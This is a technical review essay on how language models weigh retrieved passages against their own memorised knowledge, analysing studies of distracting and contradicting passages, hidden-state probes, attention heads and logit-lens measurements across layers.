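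Synthetic contexts may also exaggerate how much models rely on what they read. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote paper, points out that studies of context use tend to use artificial data, and that models favour contexts very similar to the question, which are harder to get from a real search. Yeh and Li's passages came from a real search. Repeating the attention-blocking experiment on their easy questions, but blocking every mention of the subject and leaving out any instruction to ignore prior knowledge, would show much more clearly whether relevant passages confirm a model's memory or replace it.

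## Distracting and contradicting passages

A distracting passage usually shares names, dates or events with the question, so a search system returns it for much the same reason as a relevant one. To reject it, the model has to detect that the passage doesn't support an answer, even though it is about the right subject. For the Monterey question, the relevant and distracting passages both mention the festival, the year and something burning, but only the relevant one connects a performer to a burning guitar. A list of remarks about film casting shares none of these details with the question and is much easier to dismiss.

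Yeh and Li's layer-by-layer plots fit this account. In Llama, on TriviaQA, the states for relevant, distracting and random passages largely overlap at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random passages have formed their own group. The states for relevant and distracting passages stay mixed until around layer 35 and still partly overlap at the final layer.

### How far the states overlap

Yeh and Li conclude that current models have a limited ability to tell misleading passages from informative ones. Their evidence that the hidden states for the two kinds of passage overlap comes only from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences along other directions. They trained linear probes on five pairs of conditions, but none compared relevant passages with distracting ones.

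The models' replies imply that the states differ more than the plots suggest. On easy TriviaQA questions, tuned Gemma abstained 3.1% of the time with a relevant passage and 61.8% with a distracting one. The final state determines the first token of the reply, so if refusals and answers usually begin differently, many of the states for distracting passages must differ from those for relevant passages. Lavi and colleagues' work on unanswerable questions also supports this, because they could often use a single direction to detect that a passage lacked the answer, even when the passage was close in meaning to the question.

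It's also unclear how far distracting passages move the hidden state from the no-passage state. In one place Yeh and Li describe the states for semantically similar passages as close to the no-passage states, and in another they group distracting passages with random ones as a cause of large shifts. Both descriptions could be partly right if the distracting-passage states fall near the random group when Gemma refuses and near the relevant group when it answers. Coloring each point on the plot by the type of reply would show whether they do.

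### Wrong answers instead of refusals

Tuned Gemma answered 29.7% of easy TriviaQA questions incorrectly when given a distracting passage, but only 0.7% when given a random one, because in that case it abstained on 97.6%. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on easy questions for the models whose base versions Yeh and Li could test.

| Model and dataset | Tuned, distracting | Tuned, random | Base, distracting | Base, random |
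|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 29.7 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma, NQ | 39.0 | 0.3 | 25.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 52.7 | 5.1 | 48.1 | 24.2 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 19.7 | 0.5 | 27.6 | 20.9 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 26.4 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama, NQ | 34.5 | 5.3 | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama, PopQA | 26.1 | 0.8 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 24.8 | 6.1 | 28.7 | 24.9 |

Distracting passages cause more wrong answers in all 16 comparisons. The base models rarely refuse, so their results show more clearly how much the text itself misleads. Base Gemma answered 79.5% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly with a distracting passage and 89.4% with a random one. The gap was wider for base Llama, which scored 67.7% and 91.0%.

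By accuracy alone, random passages look worse for the tuned models than distracting ones. In 10 of the 12 pairs of tuned model and dataset, the model answered more easy questions correctly with a distracting passage than with a random one. Qwen, for example, got 48.8% right on TriviaQA with a distracting passage and 33.9% with a random one. But a model that refuses less often has more chances to be wrong as well as right, so distracting passages are probably worse for a user who can't check the answers.

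Tuning doesn't reliably protect a model from being misled. When given a distracting passage, tuned Gemma abstained on more than half of the easy TriviaQA questions, yet it still gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as base Gemma. It answered 22% of the questions it attempted correctly, compared with 83% for the base model. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 57% for the tuned model and 69% for the base model.

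One explanation is that tuning makes Gemma rely more on the passage than on what it learned in training. Another is that the tuned version refuses when the passage is only on the same subject and answers when the passage contains something that looks like an answer, so the questions it attempts are the ones with the most misleading passages. Comparing the two versions of Gemma on only the question-passage pairs that the tuned version attempted would help tell these explanations apart.

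### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Yeh and Li put every distracting passage into one class, but some mislead much more than others. Amiraz and colleagues measure the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. They instruct a model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

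A passage's score is one minus the probability that the model gives "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05. The researchers can read this probability once the model has processed the prompt, without generating a reply. The score therefore depends on the model's state at the end of the prompt, as Yeh and Li's shift does, but it measures only how likely that state makes one particular refusal.

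Amiraz and colleagues first removed passages that contained or implied the correct answer, using a separate model to check for implication, so that a high score would mean distraction. This filter can miss a passage with a valid answer that the dataset doesn't list. A passage can also score high because the model ignores it and answers correctly from memory, which is the behavior Yeh and Li want on easy questions. Amiraz and colleagues respond that memory should affect all passages for a question similarly, so they use the scores to rank passages for the same question.

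### Finding and writing distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues obtained some of their passages by searching Wikipedia. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top few places even more distracting. Irrelevant passages that a better search system ranks highly have more of the features that make a passage look relevant, and these may be the same features that mislead the language model.

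They also tried to search for passages related to the question but not to its answer. If E_Q(q) is the question's embedding and E_D(a) is the answer's, the search uses the vector

E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

where λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. This did worse than the ordinary search, which returned more distracting passages both with and without the reranker.

For questions where a search finds nothing misleading, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four kinds:

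- Related-topic passages discuss something close to the question but don't answer it, like the sentence about Robert Lincoln's birth.
- Hypothetical passages describe a situation in which the answer would be different, such as wedding anniversary customs in ancient Rome.
- Negation passages mention a wrong answer in order to deny it.
- Modal passages offer a wrong answer as something that may be true.

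Of the four types, modal passages were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages were the least. This suggests that passages containing a candidate answer, even one presented as wrong, do more harm than passages that only share the question's subject.

Search with reranking produced the most distracting passage for 52% of questions, but many of these were ties. It ranked first without a tie for 8.1% of questions, slightly below negation passages at 9.3%. Taking the most distracting passage from all the methods gave much higher scores than using any single method.

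Amiraz and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, not the model. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, so the models often, but not always, agreed on which passages were most distracting. In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage names *Smokey and the Bandit II* but describes that belief as incorrect. Its distracting effect was 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

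### Accuracy with a relevant passage present

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether distractors with high scores still reduce accuracy when the prompt also contains a relevant passage. They paired the relevant passage for each NQ question with either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8), tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer with the relevant passage alone, then how many percentage points this fell with each kind of distractor.

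| Model | Relevant passage only | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors hurt every model's performance more than weak ones did, so the score predicts harm in a setting other than the one used to define it. They did less damage to the larger models in each family, but even the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 5.9 points. In the song example, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* although the prompt also contained a passage about *Honeysuckle Rose*.

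Distractors reduce accuracy more when the answer is only in the model's memory. Given five irrelevant passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly. After training on prompts with hard distractors, it answered 68.9%. The training used 800 questions from NQ, so it probably didn't teach the model many TriviaQA answers. The answers were probably already in its memory, and it learned to give them despite the passages. Training on the top results of an ordinary reranked search raised accuracy to 58.4%, so much of the gain didn't require specially chosen distractors.

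### Distractors that agree with memory

An accurate passage can still distract a model. The sentence about Robert Lincoln, for example, gives his real birth date, which a model may also have learned in training. *Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced a system called CLEAR, studied such cases by training probes on hidden states. It reported that models often amplify irrelevant context when it agrees with what they learned in training.

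If this holds generally, checking a passage against the model's memory is a poor way to filter out distractors. The check would favor the sentence about Robert, because it is true, and might reject a relevant passage that corrects an outdated belief. It would also mean that, although agreement with memory on the answer makes a correct reply more likely, agreement on some other fact can lead the model to a wrong one. But a stronger internal signal for a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence changed the answer.

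*Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, the revised version of the paper by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, renames the system ProbeRAG and gives more emphasis to two other findings. A probe can distinguish states in which a passage conflicts with the model's memory from states in which the two agree, and noise in the context increases the entropy of the states, which roughly means that they become more spread out and less predictable. Probes for three models identified conflicts with 97–98% accuracy on held-out examples from the training dataset and 80–89% on three other datasets. The lower figures better indicate accuracy in practice, because retrieved passages won't usually resemble the training examples.

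### Passages that contradict the answer

Yeh and Li's distracting class also includes contradictions, so it groups a passage claiming that Pete Townshend burned his guitar at Monterey with one that previews the festival without mentioning any guitarist. The first passage names a specific guitarist, so a model that follows it will answer confidently and wrongly, whereas the second gives the model a reason to refuse. GPT-5 labeled explicit contradictions separately, so Yeh and Li could have split the class, but they report only combined results.

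Zhang and Lin studied contradiction by itself. In 1,500 trials, they presented models with false answers framed in several ways, for instance as new discoveries. They kept only the trials in which a model switched from the correct answer to the false one. This ensured that the model had the correct answer available and that the false claim changed its reply.

The filter excludes trials in which the model resisted the false claim, so the study can't show which features of the shift are associated with being misled. A false claim that the model rejects might change the hidden state in much the same way. Zhang and Lin don't report how many trials passed the filter, and their design doesn't cover refusals, which made up most of Gemma's replies to distracting passages on TriviaQA.

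### Why Zhang and Lin infer a rotation

Zhang and Lin compared two accounts of how the correct answer loses its lead, manifold dilution and orthogonal interference. In manifold dilution, the false claim adds a vector that lengthens the hidden state, and normalization then shrinks everything in the state, including the part that supports the correct answer. In orthogonal interference, the false claim adds a vector roughly at right angles to the correct answer's unembedding vector, which turns the state.

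If dilution were the cause, the state would become much longer, but it became only slightly longer in Llama and slightly shorter in Qwen and GLM. Zhang and Lin therefore reject dilution as a general explanation. To test the second account, they measured the cosine between the shift and the correct answer's unembedding vector. They expected a value near −1 if the model was erasing the answer and near 0 if it was bypassing it. The averages lay between −0.060 and −0.146. They conclude that the model rotates its state away from the correct answer while leaving its knowledge intact, and call the result "simulated adoption" of the false claim.

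The two accounts are less distinct than this makes them sound. Zhang and Lin derive dilution by adding a vector at right angles to the original state, and any such addition makes the state longer. If the added vector is r times as long as the state, and the state points along the correct answer's unembedding vector, then

new logit = old logit / √(1 + r²)

To halve the logit this way, r would have to be about 1.73, which would double the state's length. The state did not come close to doubling in any of the three models. In Qwen and GLM it became shorter on average, which cannot result from adding a vector at right angles to it.

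If a hidden state rotates without getting longer, its component along its original direction shrinks, so the rotation can also be described as partial removal. For example, if a state of length 10 turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, its component along the original direction falls from 10 to 5. The shift has subtracted 5 from that component, and the cosine between the shift and the original state is −0.5.

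### What the small cosines imply

The shift can still be almost at right angles to the correct answer's unembedding vector, because the state doesn't point exactly along that vector. But Zhang and Lin's own formula for the logit implies that the small negative component does most of the work. Let γ be the ratio of the old length to the new one, w the unembedding vector of the correct answer, h the original state and Δ the shift. Then

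new logit = γ · (old logit + w · Δ / ‖h‖)

The correct answer's logit fell sharply in all three models, often to around zero or below. Almost all of that fall must come from the second term, w · Δ, which measures the part of the shift that points directly against the correct answer. If Δ were at right angles to w, this term would be zero and the new logit would be γ times the old one. With the average ratios, a positive logit would then fall by about 2% in Llama and rise by about 1% in Qwen and 6% in GLM.

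For example, suppose the correct answer starts with a logit of 10, w has length 20, and the shift is as long as the original state. A cosine of −0.146 makes w · Δ / ‖h‖ equal to −2.9. With GLM's average ratio of 1.06, the new logit is 1.06 × (10 − 2.9), or about 7.5. A shift at right angles to w would have given 10.6. The false claim therefore lowers the correct answer's logit, even though the cosine looks small because the shift also contains everything else the claim changed.

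The cosines are also larger than those between random vectors, which are typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. That is about 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.020 for Qwen-3-4B, which has 2,560. The measured averages are roughly four times these values in Llama, six times in Qwen and nine times in GLM. Real hidden states aren't random vectors, so the right baseline may differ. The cosines between the shift and the unembedding vectors of the other wrong options would be a better baseline.

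Erasure would also be unlikely to produce a cosine of −1, because the shift would have to do nothing except oppose the correct answer. The filter kept only trials in which the false answer won, so the shift probably also supported that answer. If it added as much support for the false answer as it removed from the correct one, and the two unembedding vectors were at right angles and of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71. Changes in topic, length and wording would bring it closer to zero. Zhang and Lin tracked the logit of the correct answer but not of the false one, so their results don't show how much of the switch came from promoting the false answer and how much from suppressing the correct one.

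Models usually answer MMLU questions with the letter of an option. If these models did, the unembedding vector represents a letter such as "B", and the cosine measures support for writing that letter rather than knowledge of the fact behind it. The hidden state could then still encode the fact even if the cosine fell.

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that the original knowledge survives, using a different kind of probe that can test hidden states for any named entity. The user marks the entity with special tokens, which a small trained addition to the model processes. When memory and context conflicted, the probe could still detect information about the conflicting entities across layers. This supports Zhang and Lin's view that a false claim doesn't erase the model's stored knowledge, although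 a trained probe can find information that the model no longer uses.

### How conflicts differ inside the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, found that probes on a model's hidden states could detect a conflict between its memory and the context before the model produced an answer. The residual stream also showed different patterns depending on whether the model went on to use its memory or the context.

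Conflicts between two passages may work differently, because neither side has to come from the model's memory. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 examples of six kinds of conflict. For each kind, they trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell prompts with conflicting passages from prompts with consistent ones.

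They also measured how widely the states spread. For each set of prompts, they calculated the share of the states' variation that lay along the ten main directions, then subtracted the share for consistent prompts from the share for conflicting ones. The difference is positive if conflict concentrates the states along a few directions and negative if it disperses them.

| Conflict | What the passages disagree about | Where the probe detects it | Effect on the states |
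|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | which claim holds at a given time | early layers | concentrates them |
| Ambiguity | different people or things with the same name | early layers | disperses them |
| Inferential | a step in a chain of reasoning | later layers | little change |
| Misinformation | a fact, where one passage is false | later layers | little change |
| Granularity | how specific the answer should be | early and late layers, less in between | disperses them |
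| Perspective | opinions or values | best in the middle layers | depends on the layer |

Yang and colleagues suggest that temporal and ambiguity conflicts are easier to detect because they have explicit markers, while the other kinds require reasoning or world knowledge. However, they attached a timestamp to each statement in one of their temporal sources, so a probe might respond to differences in dates without detecting that the statements conflict. The main trends also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from a different developer.

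These results make it unlikely that one geometric description fits every type of conflict. Zhang and Lin's false claims most resemble the misinformation type, which barely changed how widely the hidden states spread. A rotation that describes how a model accepts a false claim may not describe how it handles two documents about different people with the same name.

A probe can also detect a conflict in a model's hidden states that the model fails to resolve in its answer. For most of the six conflict types, the probe scored above 0.85 (chance is 0.5) in the middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the model answered only 27.5% of the misinformation questions and 24.8% of the inferential ones correctly. Its lowest score, 19.5%, was on temporal conflicts, which the probe detected earliest. GPT-5 did much better, with 61.5% on misinformation, 43.6% on inferential and 68.0% on temporal conflicts.

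*Hidden Commitment* (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Given two documents that supported incompatible answers, the model often chose one without mentioning the disagreement, even when the prompt asked it to disclose conflicts. The sign of the hidden state's component along one direction tracked which document the answer used, and changing that component changed the choice. Whether the model disclosed the conflict depended on a weaker signal in later layers, which the researchers could control only partly. The signal for the choice of document also appeared in Gemma 3 1B. Both models are far smaller than those in Yeh and Li's study, so larger models may not separate choosing from disclosing in the same way.

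### Separate heads for memory and context

If knowledge from the passage and knowledge from the weights reach the last token through different attention heads, the final state can support two answers at once. The entity-tracing study found that distinct sets of heads moved the two kinds of knowledge between tokens, and that entities competed for attention only with others of the same kind. When the sources agreed, their support accumulated over the layers, and the total determined how much that support influenced the answer. Basu and colleagues' patching experiments, described in the previous section, also found little overlap between the components that mattered for each source.

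*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes a strict division between memory heads and context heads. It reports that some of the most influential heads contribute to both, which it calls superposition. The methods may explain part of the disagreement, because ranking heads separately by their effect on each kind of answer and keeping the top few can produce two lists with little in common, even if many heads contribute to both kinds. Kukreja and colleagues also had to exclude heads with two roles when choosing which to mask, although those roles were retrieving an answer and responding to unrelated text.

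When a passage contradicts what the model knows, blocking the heads that read the passage should restore the original answer without weakening it, if separate heads recall the model's own knowledge. If many heads do both jobs, blocking them will also remove some of that knowledge. Measuring the logits of the true and false answers while blocking one head at a time would show which case is closer to the truth. It would also provide the comparison between promotion and suppression missing from Zhang and Lin's study.

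## How the balance between passage and memory changes across layers

In Yeh and Li's layer-by-layer plots for Llama on TriviaQA, the hidden states for all three kinds of passage overlap at layer 12. Those for random passages separate from the rest by layer 23, and those for relevant and distracting passages begin to separate from each other around layer 35.

The states for prompts without a passage start far from those for prompts with any kind of passage. After layer 35, the relevant-passage states move towards the no-passage states, and by layer 46, near the end of the model, the two groups are close together. So the states first differ by whether the prompt contains a passage, then by whether the passage is on the right subject, and later by whether it helps.

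Yeh and Li conclude that later layers increasingly favor what the model learned in training over the retrieved passages, and that this limits how much retrieval helps with hard questions. Two other studies reach similar conclusions using different measurements, but Zhang and Lin's results suggest the opposite.

### Probes at early, middle and final layers

Linear probes support the general pattern in all three models. The table shows the average distance of hidden states from the boundary of a probe that separates no-passage states from relevant-passage states, at a middle layer and at the final layer.

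| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

The distance falls in all 12 cases. The drop is 30–52% in Gemma and Qwen but only 4–25% in Llama, the model Yeh and Li chose to illustrate the effect. On StrategyQA, Llama's distance hardly changes. The probes still separate the two groups with high accuracy at the final layer, so the passage's effect is still detectable there.

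Yeh and Li trained probes on hidden states from an early layer to tell relevant passages from random ones. Accuracy was 49–63% in Gemma, close to guessing, but 62–70% in Llama and 64–77% in Qwen. The hidden states of Llama and Qwen therefore contain some information about relevance at a layer where a plot does not yet show it.

Yeh and Li didn't measure the distance between no-passage and random-passage states at a middle layer, so the probes don't show whether the late approach is specific to relevant passages.

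The plots for base Gemma and base Llama show the same late approach. Yeh and Li suggest that it is a general property of transformer decoders rather than a product of instruction tuning. The plots do make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but the base models' training to predict text could have produced the pattern. In base models, random-passage states also end up near the no-passage states, so a state can end up there even when the passage doesn't agree with the model's memory.

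### Convergence without a return to memory

Two states can become more similar even if no layer removes anything the passage contributed. Suppose that at layer 35 the states with and without a passage both have length 10 and their cosine is 0.5. If the remaining layers add the same vector of length 20 to both, at right angles to each, the new cosine is

(50 + 400) / (100 + 400) = 0.9

The states are still 10 units apart, exactly as before. They look more alike only because they now share a large component.

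That shared component could be preparation for the first word of the reply. On an easy question, Llama usually gives the right answer with or without a relevant passage, so the last layers may have to raise the logit of "Jimi" in both runs. Sharing a first word would then make the two hidden states more similar, just as having different first words could explain large shifts.

The shared component could also explain the probe distances. It would vary from question to question, which would spread the states out in directions parallel to the probe's boundary. Because Yeh and Li scale each state to length 1, more spread means a smaller distance. In the simple model used earlier, with group centers one unit either side of the boundary, an increase in spread from 1.44 to 2.10 would be enough to reduce Llama's distance on TriviaQA from 0.57 to 0.43, even if the centers did not move.

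With a relevant passage, Llama answered most of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, so the information from the passage usually remained available through the last layers. This is also evidence against a general return to memory in those layers.

Splitting the plots by whether the passage changed the answer would help separate the two explanations. If the states converge only when the answer's first word stays the same, their convergence is poor evidence that the model is drawing on memory. If they converge just as much when the passage changes "Pete" to "Jimi", they can't be converging because the model is preparing the same first word.

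### Removing the answer from the passage

Sun and colleagues made a more targeted comparison while developing Layer Fused Decoding, a method for making models rely more on retrieved text. They gave Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, an NQ question with a document containing the answer, then deleted the text that supplied the answer and ran the prompt again. Both runs included a document, so the difference between them comes mostly from the answer text, not from the presence of a passage.

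Their first measure, SimHidden, compares the feed-forward network's output at the last prompt token in the two runs:

SimHidden_l = cos(u_l, û_l)

Here u_l is layer l's output with the answer text, and û_l is the output without it. A low value means the answer text greatly changes what this layer's feed-forward network produces.

The second measure, DiffAttn, compares the attention weights at the same position before and after blocking attention to the answer text. Blocking redistributes that text's share of attention over the other tokens. For each head, Sun and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and new weights, which is zero when they are identical, and then averaged it over the layer's heads.

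If the other attention scores don't change, the divergence for a head depends only on a, the share of attention it gave to the answer text:

JSD = ½ [a ln 2 + (1 − a) ln((2 − 2a)/(2 − a)) + ln(2/(2 − a))]

DiffAttn is 0.036 when the last token gives 10% of its attention to the answer and 0.075 when it gives 20%, so DiffAttn roughly measures how much attention the last token gives to the answer. Basu and colleagues found that heads can attend to an answer in the passage even when the model replies from memory.

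Sun and colleagues divide Llama2's layers into three bands:

- In layers 1–14, similarity is high and attention to the answer text is low. They describe these layers as processing local context.
- In layers 15–26, similarity falls and attention to the answer rises, with a peak at layer 21. They describe these layers as retrieving information from the documents.
- In layers 27–32, similarity rebounds by up to 0.1, and DiffAttn ends up to 0.06 below its peak. They take this as a sign that the model is relying more on internal knowledge.

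Three other models show a similar pattern on both NQ and HotpotQA, although the late band is shorter.

| Model | Layers | Early | Middle | Late | Peak of DiffAttn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–26 | 27–32 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–29 | 30–32 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1–16 | 17–27 | 28–30 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1–19 | 20–33 | 34–36 | 24 |

Sun and colleagues also added up to 12 random documents to Llama2's prompt. With more than eight, the answer text changed the feed-forward outputs more. They suggest that some noise makes the model focus more on the answer.

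### What the late rebound measures

The rebound involves a different quantity from Yeh and Li's late convergence, though the two look similar. Yeh and Li compared the complete hidden state, which is the running total of everything earlier layers have added, whereas SimHidden compares only what one layer's feed-forward network adds. If the network adds nearly the same vector in both runs, the difference that earlier layers created is still in the total, so a late rebound can occur without any loss of information from the passage.

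The fall in attention is also ambiguous. By layer 27, the last token's hidden state may already contain the necessary information from the document, making further attention to it unnecessary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, suggesting that late layers may process contextual information the model has already captured.

A shared first word may explain this result less well than it explains Yeh and Li's. The prompts published by Sun and colleagues include an instruction to reply "NO-RES" if the documents don't contain the answer. If the layer measurements used this instruction, deleting the answer text should sometimes have changed the first word from a name to "NO", which would make the late layers' outputs differ. But Llama2 may have ignored the instruction and answered anyway.

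Neither measure tracks the answer the model would give from memory. To test whether late layers favor that answer, researchers need to know which words the hidden state supports at each layer.

### Reading an answer from the middle of the model

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by treating an intermediate state as if it were the final one. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which is to apply the model's final normalization and its unembedding vectors to the state at layer l:

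logit_l(t) = w_t · norm(h_l)

At the last layer, these are the model's real logits, while at layer 20 they are the logits it would produce if the later layers added nothing.

The lens is most reliable near the end of the model. Training never required the state at layer 10 to work with the unembedding vectors, so an answer can rank low there even if the state contains the information in another form. Ranks also don't show margins, so an answer that is barely first looks the same as one that is far ahead.

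In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) used the lens to study cases where a passage contradicts a model's memory. They sampled 500 such cases from the NQ training set and tracked the rank of the correct answer, which the passage supported. In 282 cases (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the output. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the intermediate layers but dropped in later ones. In the other 128, it stayed first until the last layer.

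Ma and colleagues call this parametric suppression. They propose that attention brings the right answer into the hidden state, and feed-forward networks in deep layers then overwrite it with a memorized one. The counts support the first claim better than the second, because they suggest that the state often favored the correct answer for a while but don't show what replaced it.

In the paper's main example, the question asks how many episodes are in season 5 of a television series. The dataset gives 111 as the correct answer. This is the leading candidate in the intermediate layers, but the model outputs 5. That number is already in the question, so the model may have copied it instead of recalling it. Contextual entrainment, described in the section on attention heads, would produce this kind of error without any conflict with memory.

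Some of the 128 losses at the last layer could also be changes in wording. If a model is about to write "The song was by Cliff Richard", the lens might rank "Cliff" highest until the last layer raises the logit of "The". Ma and colleagues would need to separate the cases where a rival answer takes over from those where an opening word does.

They have some further evidence about the feed-forward networks. They call a layer suppressive if its feed-forward output u_l satisfies

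u_l · w_t < 0

where w_t is the unembedding vector of the answer they want to restore. They report that this test finds over 70% of the layers that causal tracing identifies as interfering with the answer. But recall on its own can be high because a test flags many layers. If about half of all layers had a negative product for unrelated reasons, the test would already find about half of the interfering ones.

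### When late layers move away from memory

Zhang and Lin found the opposite change in about the same layers. When a false claim made a model give up a correct answer, the correct answer's logit fell most in the final 20% of layers, which is about the last six of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues associate their late band, the last six of Llama2's 32 layers, with more use of memory.

The late fall means that the remembered answer ends with less support in these cases than it would otherwise have had, but the last layers don't necessarily erase it. A correct answer's logit often rises steeply near the end of a model even when there is no conflict. If a false claim prevents that rise, the curves with and without the claim will separate in the last layers, even if earlier layers caused the change.

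These results are compatible because the two studies selected cases with opposite outcomes. Ma and colleagues examined what they call error cases, in which the model failed to give the answer in the passage, so another answer must have ranked higher by the final layer. Zhang and Lin kept only the questions on which the model adopted the passage's false answer, so that answer must have ended up ranked above the remembered one.

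The choice of cases therefore fixed the direction of any late change before anyone measured it. Each study could discover only where in the model the losing answer fell behind, and in both studies this often happened in the later layers.

The overall effect can't be inferred from either group. Suppose there are 1,000 conflicts, and in each one either the passage's answer or the remembered answer leads.

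| Ahead at a middle layer | Ahead at the end | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Memory | 110 |
| Memory | Memory | 90 |
| Memory | Passage | 300 |
| Passage | Passage | 500 |

The model fails to follow the passage in 200 cases, and in 110 of these (55%) the passage's answer was ahead at the middle layer. A study of only the failures would find about as much suppression as Ma and colleagues did. Across all cases, however, the number in which the passage's answer is ahead grows from 610 at the middle layer to 800 at the end, so the late layers favor the passage overall. This growth comes from 300 cases in which the passage's answer moves ahead only after the middle layer. If there were 30 such cases instead, the overall conclusion would be reversed, but the sample of failures would be the same.

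Ma and colleagues concede that some changes of rank may be legitimate steps in reasoning. One could tell how unusual the 282 cases are by counting how often a remembered answer leads and then falls behind when the model does follow the passage.

The studies also differ in which source was right. In Ma and colleagues' study, the passage was correct and the model's answer was wrong, while in Zhang and Lin's it was the reverse. A model might treat a true passage differently from a false one, so even combining the two samples wouldn't give a fair comparison.

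### How often models follow the passage

Models often follow a passage that contradicts their memory, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the type of fact. Ma and colleagues tested four models on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the true answer in a passage with a plausible alternative. With ordinary decoding, the baseline, the models gave the passage's answer 45–71% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single conflicting passage in 94–100% of cases.

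In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested seven models that process both text and images on facts about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each model, they used only the facts it could recall when nothing contradicted them, then showed it a contradicting statement and recorded how often it still answered from memory. Unlike Zhang and Lin, they kept the cases where the model answered from memory.

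When the prompt named the subject in text, Gemma-3-27B answered from memory at most 13.1% of the time for any type of fact. Ministral-3-14B did so for 91.1% of questions about which country a building is in, but only 7.0% of questions about a celebrity's year of birth. An average over all conflicts would be a poor estimate for either kind of question, and a sample of failures would mostly contain the types of fact that a model most often answers from memory.

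### Memory in the earlier layers

Paraselli and colleagues also found that memory is an important influence well before the last layers. Feed-forward networks in early and middle layers add remembered facts at the tokens that name the subject. When the contradicting statement comes first, the subject's tokens can attend to it, which weakens what the networks add.

To test this, the researchers blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the statement, and the models then favored the remembered answer much more. When the researchers also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the passage must therefore act largely by changing later feed-forward outputs.

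A model takes more layers to recognize a building from a picture than from its name, so the conflict comes too late to stop the networks from adding the remembered fact. Gemma-3-12B answered questions about a building's country from memory 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it included a picture instead.

This doesn't rule out a late effect at the last prompt token. Remembered information could enter the model in early layers, at the subject, and reach the last token only when attention heads in later layers copy it there. Support for the remembered answer would then rise late because the information arrived late, which wouldn't show that the model stores its memories in late layers or gives them more weight there.

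The role of a component can also change with the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removing almost any component made the remembered answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely when the prompt presented a false answer coherently. Results were mixed when the prompt only substituted a wrong answer. A layer that seems to favor memory in one experiment may therefore favor the passage in another.

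### Late decisions in other conflicts

Competition between answers also appears in late layers when both sides of the conflict are in the prompt, rather than one being in the model's memory. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* applied the logit lens to prompts with conflicting worked examples and found strong signs that the models resolved the conflict in their final layers.

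*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts within a model's memory rather than between memory and a passage. It compared a GPT-2 XL model that had learned contradictory facts with one that had learned consistent facts. Certainty about the next word rose at the same pace in both models until layer 40 of 48, then diverged.

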